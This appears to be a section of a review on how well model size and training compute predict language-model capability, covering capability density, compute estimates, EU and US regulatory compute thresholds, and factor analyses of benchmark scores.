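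A developer planning a larger version of its own model can learn something from parameter count, provided that the data and training method stay much the same. However, *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that each added parameter brings a smaller gain on arithmetic and algorithmic problems than the last. Parameter count doesn't help predict which items a particular model will get right, because it is the same for every item. It also doesn't help predict which benchmarks suit a model, so two models of equal size get the same forecast on a new coding test, even if one was trained on far more code.

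### Capability per parameter over time

Small models are cheaper to run, so developers have a commercial reason to make them more capable, which weakens the link between size and ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 training tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may train a small model on far more data than this ratio suggests. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would have a loss of 2.00, the same as Gopher, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. This estimate is rough, because the formula was fitted to models trained on far fewer than 10 trillion tokens.

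Xiao and colleagues measure this kind of efficiency as capability density:

density = effective parameter count / actual parameter count

A model's effective parameter count is the size at which a reference model would match its benchmark score. To find it, researchers train a series of small reference models and estimate how scores would rise with size if every model had one trillion training tokens. A model's density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual one, so a model with 2 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

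Among 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or grew about 12-fold in a year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B was released about four months after Mistral-7B and roughly matched it with 35% of the parameters. The rate depends on the choice of benchmarks, but evidence from later models is similar. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that the size needed to reach one benchmark score fell about tenfold in the past year. At that rate, a model could match one released a year earlier with ten times as many parameters, so comparing models by parameter count also requires knowing their release dates.

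These figures partly reflect more training data, not just better methods. The reference models were trained on one trillion tokens, so a model trained on more data counts as denser. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 17 billion parameters trained on one trillion, which gives it a density of 2.4 without any change of method. Some of the gain may also come from training for the tests. *Small models, big threats* reports that many people suspect developers of overfitting models to benchmarks. The trends also describe the best models of each period, and later versions are not always better. In *CyberCertBench*, Google's Gemma 3 models scored lower on average than the Gemma 2 models.

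Small models have caught up with larger ones much more in some abilities than in others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score that only the top 2% of models of a given size exceed. For recent models with 13 billion parameters, that score was about 94% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy test on which larger models still score higher.

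In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) explains that a model can learn a general method for solving equations, and better training can fit that method into fewer parameters. But the model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened, so its parameters have to store that fact. Specifying one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits, and a model can store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so each such fact takes up at least two to five parameters.

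To test this, Li wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers tracked the logarithm of parameter count with an R² of 0.91. If models of a given size had gained knowledge as fast as other abilities, their accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result needs replication, because the paper is a preprint by a single author who designed the questions to isolate this effect. It does agree with the gap between MATH and MMLU-Pro.

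Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of only 0.11 between parameter count and their smaller factor for reading and knowledge. This does not necessarily contradict the previous point, because that factor excludes whatever the general factor already explains, and smaller models may do well on the standard subjects in those tests.

Parameter count is a fairly good proxy for how many obscure facts a model remembers, but a much poorer one for how well it reasons. The number of facts a model has memorised may matter less to a user whose model can search the web.

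### Distilled models

In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, to imitate the answers or probabilities produced by a larger model, the teacher. The student's ability then depends partly on its teacher, and its parameter count doesn't reflect this. For example, two students with 3 billion parameters each may differ in ability because one learned from a stronger teacher.

Distilled models are not necessarily unusually capable for their size. Xiao and colleagues compared some models with smaller versions made by distillation or by pruning, which removes parameters from a finished model. The smaller versions usually had lower density than the originals, but they could still have been better than ordinary models of the same size. For example, if an 8-billion-parameter original has a density of 2 and its 2-billion-parameter student has a density of 1.5, the student still performs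 like a reference model with 3 billion parameters. The evidence dates from 2024 and covers only the methods in common use then.

### Which parameters to count

Even when a developer publishes everything about a model, there may be more than one defensible way to count its parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, because models of different depths then followed a single trend. Leaving them out makes little difference to the count for a large model, but in one of their smallest networks, with two layers and a width of 128, the token embeddings have about 16 times as many parameters as the layers.

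The choice of which parameters to count matters far more in a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for one token. Suppose a model has 10 billion shared parameters and 100 experts of 10 billion each, and the router picks two. It has 1,010 billion total parameters but only 30 billion active ones, so it needs the memory of a very large model but does about as much calculation per token as a medium-sized one.

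Whether total or active parameters are the better proxy may depend on the ability being tested. Li found that total parameters predicted the knowledge of mixture-of-experts models with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.41 for active parameters. This makes sense because a fact can be stored in any expert. Total parameters may not be the better guide to reasoning, which may depend more on how much calculation the model does for each token. Testers can avoid the choice by using prediction error, which they can measure without counting parameters. The two mixture-of-experts models that Huang and colleagues tested on coding, Mixtral-8x7B and Jamba-52B, fell close to the same line relating prediction error to scores as the other models.

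### Undisclosed sizes

Developers often keep the parameter counts of the most widely used models secret, so size is not always easy to look up. Studies of size and ability therefore rely mainly on open models, and their results may not carry over to the leading commercial ones.

Outsiders can estimate an undisclosed parameter count only roughly. One method infers the count from a model's price and speed. Li puts its uncertainty at a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know what hardware and software the company uses. Li's own method uses the share of questions about obscure facts that a model answers correctly. Its 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction, so the interval for an estimate of 300 billion parameters is roughly 100 to 900 billion. The estimate may be too low for models with strict safety training, because they sometimes refuse to answer questions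 they could have answered correctly.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates a model's minimum size from how accurately it has memorised well-known texts. For some developers, this minimum rises sharply from one generation of models to the next. Others appear to keep their models below a fixed size, so their parameter counts would reflect little of any progress they make by other means.

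A parameter count estimated from memorised facts or texts is also not independent of testing. If someone gives a model 1,400 questions, converts its score into a parameter count and judges its capability from that count, the judgment still rests on a test score. The conversion adds error, so the score would have been more informative by itself.

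## Training compute as a proxy and as a legal threshold

Unlike parameter count, training compute reflects how much text a model learned from as well as the model's size, because every extra parameter and every extra token adds operations to the training run. Lawmakers in the European Union and some American states also use training compute to decide which models must meet special safety duties.

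### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from following one parameter while the model processes one token. To predict what comes next, the model multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how to reduce the error. It calculates how the error depends on the parameter and also how it depends on the input, because it needs the second result to continue to the layer before. Each of these takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass costs four operations.

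Meta trained LLaMA-3.1-405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

The formula is approximate because it leaves out the operations that relate each token to earlier ones, which add up when the texts are long. For a mixture-of-experts model, N must be the number of active parameters, because each token passes through only a few experts. A model with 1,010 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active, needs about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. Using the total count would give 6.1 × 10²⁵, more than 30 times as much.

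Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticizes laws for not specifying whether to count all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model or only the active ones, and recommends counting all of them. Adding up the operations that the chips perform resolves this, because the total includes the training of every expert, but only on the tokens that the router sent to it.

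One can also estimate compute from the hardware. If 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 60 days at 40% of their rated speed, they perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A cloud company that checks a developer's figure this way has to know or guess what percentage of their rated speed the chips reached. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss both methods and call for standard ones, because complex designs are hard to assess.

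Heim and Koessler think the exact method of measuring compute is not critical, because the compute of leading models grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 30% error equals little more than two months of growth. An error of that size could still determine whether a model near a legal threshold comes under the rules.

### What compute adds to parameter count

The formula gives about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Compute is a better measure of their relative capability than parameter count, which would rank Gopher far above Chinchilla. But the two models' compute is about equal, and Chinchilla clearly outperforms Gopher on the benchmarks.

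Compute has a larger advantage over parameter count when developers train small models on a lot of text. The model that matched Gopher's predicted loss with 13 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens is much smaller than Gopher but would take about 1.5 times as much compute, so compute is by far the better guide in this case.

Much of Hooker's evidence against the idea that bigger is better concerns parameter counts, and it is weaker when size is measured by training compute. For example, she notes that Falcon 180B does worse than Llama-3 8B despite having over 22 times as many parameters. But Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute to train. Hooker also reports that the best score on a public leaderboard by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose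 from 38.6% to 77.2% in two years. Developers were training small models on much more text by then, so some of that rise reflects extra compute.

Still, the proxy fails seriously when a model performs worse than another trained with a fifth of the compute. Hooker attributes such cases to better data, network designs and training methods. Developers who remove duplicates and low-quality text from a training set, for example, can reach the same performance with less compute.

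### The falling cost of a given capability

Because methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than actual compute, but much harder to measure, because it requires an estimate of the efficiency gain.

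Estimates of that gain vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figure of about 3 times a year concerns pre-training. It describes how fast the compute needed to reach a given prediction error has fallen. Ho and colleagues instead estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen, using the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

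capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, because those models share a training recipe. The average over three LLaMA families was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. The increase in compute that would have had the same effect is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times.

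That estimate rests on three families with four models each. LLaMA 2 implies a gain of about 4 times a year, and LLaMA 3.1 about 20 times. The 3.1 family has a lower k, so compute appears to help less and the method attributes more of the observed progress to efficiency. Ho and colleagues distrust this result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 means no gain. Epoch AI's plain-language summary gives only the central figure of six. The method also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to check.

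Other estimates from 2025, of 16 to 60 times a year, measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a leading model falls after its release. Later developers can use published methods and train on the leading model's answers, so the figures don't imply that the next leading model will need 16 to 60 times less compute than it would have needed a year earlier. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their analysis because the teacher model's compute would have distorted the relationship.

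The choice of rate matters a lot for any fixed threshold. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP two years earlier.

| Yearly gain | What it measures | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Same prediction error | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | Same capability, leading models | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 16 times | Catch-up, low estimate | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP |
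| 60 times | Catch-up, high estimate | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would within two years miss models as capable as some it was meant to cover. Compute also becomes cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting chips for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million, and cite an estimate that compute per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. If training efficiency also triples each year, the same capability would cost about $400,000 after two years. More developers could then afford it, including some the threshold was meant to exempt.

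### Compute after pre-training and during use

C = 6ND describes pre-training, but developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes 100 attempts at each of a million problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating those trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, because generating a token needs only the two forward operations per parameter. Training on all of them takes another 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is about 13% of the compute needed to pre-train the same model on 10 trillion tokens. With ten times as many attempts, reinforcement learning would take more compute than pre-training.

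In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that later training usually adds about 1% to the total and at most about 14% for the large models they knew of, and that many firms modify the same model repeatedly, so recounting each time would be a burden. The concern about burden still applies, but the argument that later training is too small to matter no longer holds up well, because it depended on developers continuing to use little compute for it.

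A company's newest flagship model may no longer be the one trained with the most compute. OpenAI has not published the figures, but Epoch AI estimates that it probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference about as large as a year's progress by leading models. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute because it could gain more by expanding the later stages of training on a smaller model than by pre-training a larger one. Epoch AI did not expect the fall in compute to last.

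A finished model can also use more compute while it answers. LLaMA-3.1-405B needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, so an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 4 × 10¹⁶. Training the model took as much compute as more than 900 million such answers, but the extra reasoning may still determine whether an answer is right. On one index, xAI's Grok 4.7 scores 46 or 42 depending on its reasoning effort, although its weights, and therefore its training compute, are the same.

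*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that the whole strategy of regulating models by training compute is under threat, because a user could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it by giving it more compute to answer with. It also notes that gains from extra reasoning tend to level off, and that a user who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much compute might not be able to make good use of most of it. A law could try to count the compute used for answers as well, but whether it covered a model would then depend on how each customer used the model, which a developer can't know in advance.

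### Thresholds in European and American law

The AI Act has two compute thresholds. Under the lower one, set out in European Commission guidance, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. At the catch-up rates in the table, a model could fall below this threshold and still match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP two years earlier.

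The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text in force on 27 July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with less compute also qualifies if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has them, but the article doesn't name a test or a pass mark.

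The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in the European Union's Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, benchmark results, and the number of users.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that they will meet it. With the notice, a provider may argue that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The provider must prove this, and the model stays in the class if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient. If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

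Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

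Under Recital 111 of the Act, cumulative compute includes compute used for work intended to improve the model before its release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. This definition is broader than the one Heim and Koessler recommend, and it is better suited to models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. It also partly covers distillation, because it includes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, but the recital does not mention the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

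According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For LLaMA-3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This rule spares firms that make small adjustments, but it is based on the assumption that large gains in capability need large amounts of compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, usually at a small fraction of the original training cost. A firm could therefore make a model far more capable without coming near the threshold.

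In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold and includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also combines a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a revenue test.

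California's threshold is ten times higher than the European one. It is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a developer can't rebut it, and the law doesn't cover a model trained with fewer operations, however capable it is. This makes the law more predictable but also more likely to exclude capable models as training becomes more efficient.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for these thresholds because regulators must sometimes decide whether a rule applies before anyone can test the model. Some precautions, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, have to be in place during training. The developer already has an estimate of compute by then, and outsiders can check it, which leaves little room for dispute.

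Compute also tracks cost. Few start-ups or universities can pay for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a high threshold places the regulatory burden on companies that can afford it. Regulators use similarly crude filters elsewhere. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, whether or not a particular platform has been shown to be harmful.

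Compute can be a useful threshold without measuring danger precisely. Heim and Koessler describe compute as correlating with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so the overall correlation between compute and risk is weaker than any of the three. They would therefore mostly use compute to trigger only light or provisional duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

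*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that evaluations should not be the primary threshold because they can't account for every risk an advanced system might pose. A model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has written a test for. A compute threshold at least draws the regulator's attention to the model, but it doesn't show what the ability is or whether the model has it.

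Hooker rejects compute thresholds in their present form as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objects partly because no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. The American executive order had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six but did not clearly present more risk than earlier models. Developers could avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

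Heim and Koessler acknowledge great uncertainty about where a threshold should be. A badly placed threshold does limited damage if it only leads to a notice and some tests, but the European one also triggers continuing duties, such as reporting incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. The measures a provider must take to reduce risk, however, depend on the risks it finds, so compute does not determine them directly.

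Hooker also objects that compute misses most of what makes a system dangerous. Two models with the same training compute get the same classification even if only one has had safety training. Companies also combine several models, or give one model access to search engines and other tools, and the result may be riskier than any of its parts. Smaller models can already produce toxic text or reveal private information from their training data.

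This criticism is right about compute as a measure of risk, but it is less convincing about compute as a first filter, because the tests that follow can take safety training and tools into account. That defense fails when the filter misses a dangerous model, because there may then be no requirement to test it. Gains in efficiency and extra reasoning make such misses more likely. The European law can still reach such a model by designating it, if the Commission learns of its capabilities in time. Heim and Koessler also say that most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would apply rules on copyright and privacy to every general-purpose model, and deal with discrimination in hiring through rules on how employers use AI.

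Hooker also warned that developers could manipulate a count that the law left undefined. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) answered part of this objection by publishing guidelines with an annex on what counts as training compute.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers another reason to find ways to use less compute. Heim and Koessler regard better methods as ordinary progress rather than evasion. Developers already have a strong reason to save compute because they pay for it, so the added incentive probably matters mainly for models close to a threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that a threshold on a single quantity departs from the technological neutrality of the original AI Act, which regulated systems by their use.

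Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. This was a strong argument when GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, but if Epoch AI is right about GPT-5, that pattern no longer holds reliably. Leading models still need a great deal of compute, however, and a filter set well below the largest training runs depends only on this weaker claim.

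### Which way to move a threshold

Lowering a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient keeps the capability of the covered models roughly constant, but it also brings in many more models and smaller developers. Even if the thresholds don't change, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the number above each threshold growing faster each year.

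Heim and Koessler therefore say it isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. If models just above it prove fairly harmless, a regulator could raise it and concentrate on models trained with more compute. There is a case for lowering it if society becomes more vulnerable to misuse or attackers become more numerous. A regulator concerned about a particular dangerous ability, such as helping to make weapons, needs a threshold that falls as less compute is needed to produce that ability. If the regulator mainly wants early warning from the most advanced developers, the threshold needs to rise with the largest training runs.

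Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that a threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far would similarly capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a relative threshold would stop covering a dangerous model once enough others had overtaken it, even though the model would be no less dangerous. A percentile also makes it hard for a developer to know before training whether its model will be covered, because that depends on what competitors release.

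Erben and colleagues prefer regular reviews by regulators and experts. They also want clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that a training run will exceed the threshold before it has to give notice. California has chosen a version of regular review. Its Department of Technology is due to recommend each year from 2027 whether to change the definitions.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the European thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. An internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update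 but that the Commission had not committed to one. It also reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August.

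## Whether the general factor is just model size

The general factor in benchmark scores may measure the same thing as model size. The models on one large public leaderboard range from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, and the larger ones tend to do better at almost everything. A factor analysis of their scores could therefore find a strong general factor that is little more than a ranking of the models by size.

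The early factor studies of language models compared models of different sizes, and their largest factors correlated with parameter count. A school would have the same problem if it gave tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and long jump to all its pupils between the ages of 5 and 15. Older children would do better on all three, so the scores would correlate, and a factor analysis would find a general factor that mostly reflected age. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children of the same age.

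If the general factor is just model size, a buyer could learn nearly as much about general capability from a parameter count as from a battery of tests. Otherwise, two models of equal size can differ in general capability, and the buyer has to test them to find out which is better.

### Removing size from a correlation

A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after removing what each of them shares with a third. For two tests, A and B, and size, S, the formula is

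partial correlation = (r(AB) − r(AS) × r(BS)) / √((1 − r(AS)²) × (1 − r(BS)²))

where r(AB) is the ordinary correlation between the tests, and r(AS) and r(BS) are their correlations with size. Researchers usually take the logarithm of the parameter count as S, because scores depend more on how many times larger a model is than on how many parameters it has gained.

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.64 and each correlates at 0.55 with size. If size were all they had in common, they would correlate at 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. Subtracting this from 0.64 leaves 0.3375. Removing size also removes part of the variation in each test, so the partial correlation formula divides by 1 − 0.3025 = 0.6975, which gives 0.48. Among models of the same size, those that did well on one test would still tend to do well on the other. For size to explain all of the 0.64 correlation, each test would have to correlate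 at 0.8 with size.

The same arithmetic gives a rough answer for the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac analysed. The tests had an average loading of 0.81 on the general factor, which correlated at 0.54 with parameter count. If size affects the tests only through that factor, a typical test correlates at about 0.44 with size, and controlling for size would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.67. If we use their rank correlation of 0.62 instead, the average would fall to about 0.64. Most of the correlation between these tests must therefore come from something other than parameter count.

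### Nineteen tasks with size removed

Ryan Kearns tests the hypothesis directly in his University of Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He used 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when researchers compiled it. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and working out whether a logical formula is true. The leaderboard presents them all as multiple-choice questions.

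The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that both involve recalling details from a list, and the lowest was 0.11. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. Size accounted for 52% of the variance in scores on the task it predicted best and only 12% on the task it predicted worst.

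To remove the effect of size, he calculated how far each model scored above or below the curve and correlated these differences between tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48, the same as in the invented example, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. The first eigenvalue, which measures the variation across all the tasks captured by the strongest single dimension, fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Size therefore accounted for about a quarter of the average correlation and a fifth of the first eigenvalue.

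The factor that remains after controlling for parameter count may still partly reflect scale, because parameter count leaves out training data. It may also reflect progress over time. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) finds that benchmark performance correlates most strongly with model size and release date. Krakauer controlled for release date in his much smaller sample and still found a dominant component, but he did not control for size. Kearns controlled for size but not release date. Controlling for both would probably leave a weaker factor than either of them found.

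### A factor model that includes size

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion than these correlations support. He calls the general factor "illusory" and argues that it is best explained as a proxy for scale. His main evidence is what he calls the structured capabilities model, which adds size to the usual equation of factor analysis:

f = w log N + u

x = Lf + e

The second equation is unchanged, and f is still a model's levels on the factors. Of the new terms, w is the effect of size on each factor, and u is everything else that raises or lowers a model's level on a factor. Size affects abilities, which in turn affect scores, but a model can still have more of an ability than others of its size.

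Kearns also transformed the scores, because a straight line is a poor description of a score that cannot rise above 100% and seldom stays far below the level of guessing. Apart from a shift and a rescaling for each task, the transformed score is

log((score − c) / (1 − score))

where c is the score that a model would get by guessing. With four answer options, c is 25%, so a score of 40% becomes −1.4, 62.5% becomes 0 and 85% becomes 1.4. The same gain in percentage points counts for more near the limits. Going from 85% to 97% adds 1.8 units, while going from 62.5% to 74.5% adds only 0.7.

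He fitted the factor model with and without each of these changes, and the thesis gives the factors for three of the four versions. The shares in the table are percentages of the variance the tasks have in common, and the last column gives the R² between each factor and the logarithm of parameter count.

| Scores | Size included | Shares of largest factors | R² with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72%, 16% | 0.47, 0.42 |
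| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 |

The transformation of the scores, more than the inclusion of size, split the dominant factor. The middle row, which uses transformed scores without size, has almost the same factors as the last row, which includes size. Kearns compares the first and last rows and attributes the disappearance of the dominant factor to size, but those rows also differ in the transformation. Kearns does not report the shares for original scores with size included, which would complete the comparison.

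Parameter count explained less than half of the variance between models even on the 72% factor (R² = 0.47), so that factor was not simply size.

Splitting a factor also does not remove what its parts share. In the last version, the two largest factors both rise with model size. If both relationships were linear, this alone would make the factors correlate at about 0.46. A further analysis could treat this overlap as a higher-order general factor.

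The three factors may partly separate easy tasks from hard ones. Kearns interprets the largest as simple counting and parsing, the next as reasoning and a feel for language, and the third as reasoning over many steps. Each successive factor starts to rise at a larger model size. Easy tasks distinguish mainly among small models and hard tasks among large ones, so tasks that differ only in difficulty could appear to measure different abilities.

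Including size improves the fit by one measure and worsens it by another. Kearns relies partly on the Bayesian information criterion, which falls when a statistical model makes the data more probable and rises with each extra parameter, so lower values are better. Including size reduced the criterion from 222,703 to 219,439 for the transformed scores, but the RMSEA, for which lower is also better, rose from 0.062 to 0.068. The first result confirms that size carries information about these abilities, which is not in dispute, but it does not show that the abilities are only size.

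### Predicting the tasks left out

Kearns then withheld each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80% of models' scores on the withheld task to learn how it depends on those abilities, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. This is easier than predicting results on a new benchmark, because the prediction draws on thousands of scores from the same task, and all the tasks share a format.

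The structured capabilities model had an average squared error of 1.156 in transformed units, compared with 1.473 for principal components, which observational scaling laws use to forecast results, and 3.561 for parameter count alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). Kearns's test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same tasks. A paired test on his published figures is more suitable, but the difference is still not significant (p ≈ 0.18).

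One task, Temporal sequences, has errors of 5.9, 10.1 and 25.3, which inflate all three averages. Without it, the averages are 0.89, 0.99 and 2.35, and his model's lead over principal components shrinks by about two-thirds. There is therefore little reason to prefer one to the other for prediction.

Both methods predicted better than parameter count on all 19 tasks. Principal components are computed from the scores alone, and if they had only recovered each model's size, they should have predicted about as well as size itself. Kearns used five components, so some of the advantage may come from the four smaller ones rather than from the general dimension. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmark scores contain little general information beyond size.

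### Size as a cause of ability

The general factor could be real even if it correlated perfectly with model size. Age predicts children's reading ability well, but ten-year-olds really do read better than five-year-olds. If extra parameters make a model better at many things, then size is a cause of general capability, and controlling the scores for size also removes some of that capability. Kearns's own equations treat size as a cause of ability, though he notes that his data cannot establish causation.

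The correlation between size and the factor also leaves open how size has its effect. More parameters might strengthen a single capacity that every task uses, or they might improve many separate skills, for instance by letting a model store more facts and do more calculation per token. The second possibility resembles Thomson's account of human intelligence and would limit predictions about untested kinds of task in the same way.

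### Six benchmarks instead of one

Hardy and colleagues studied 4,281 models from the same leaderboard but used all six of its benchmarks. Besides BIG-Bench Hard, these were MMLU-Pro (knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), the hardest problems from MATH, IFEval (following instructions) and MuSR (reasoning that combines several pieces of information without strict logic). They analysed answers to individual questions rather than average scores. The benchmarks had more than 20,000 questions, too many for one analysis, so they repeatedly drew random samples of them and combined the results.

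They compared six structures and preferred a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor and a smaller factor specific to the benchmark. All the factors are unrelated. The specific factor for MMLU-Pro, for example, covers whatever makes a model better at MMLU-Pro than its general level would suggest. The bifactor model predicted withheld answers with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone. Six unrelated benchmark factors also reached 0.95, but that structure cannot explain why scores on different benchmarks correlate.

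Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each factor changes with model size, controlling for the type of post-training a model had received and the account that had submitted it. The effects below are for a tenfold increase in parameter count, in the units of each factor.

| Factor | Effect of size | Reliability of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 |
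| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 |

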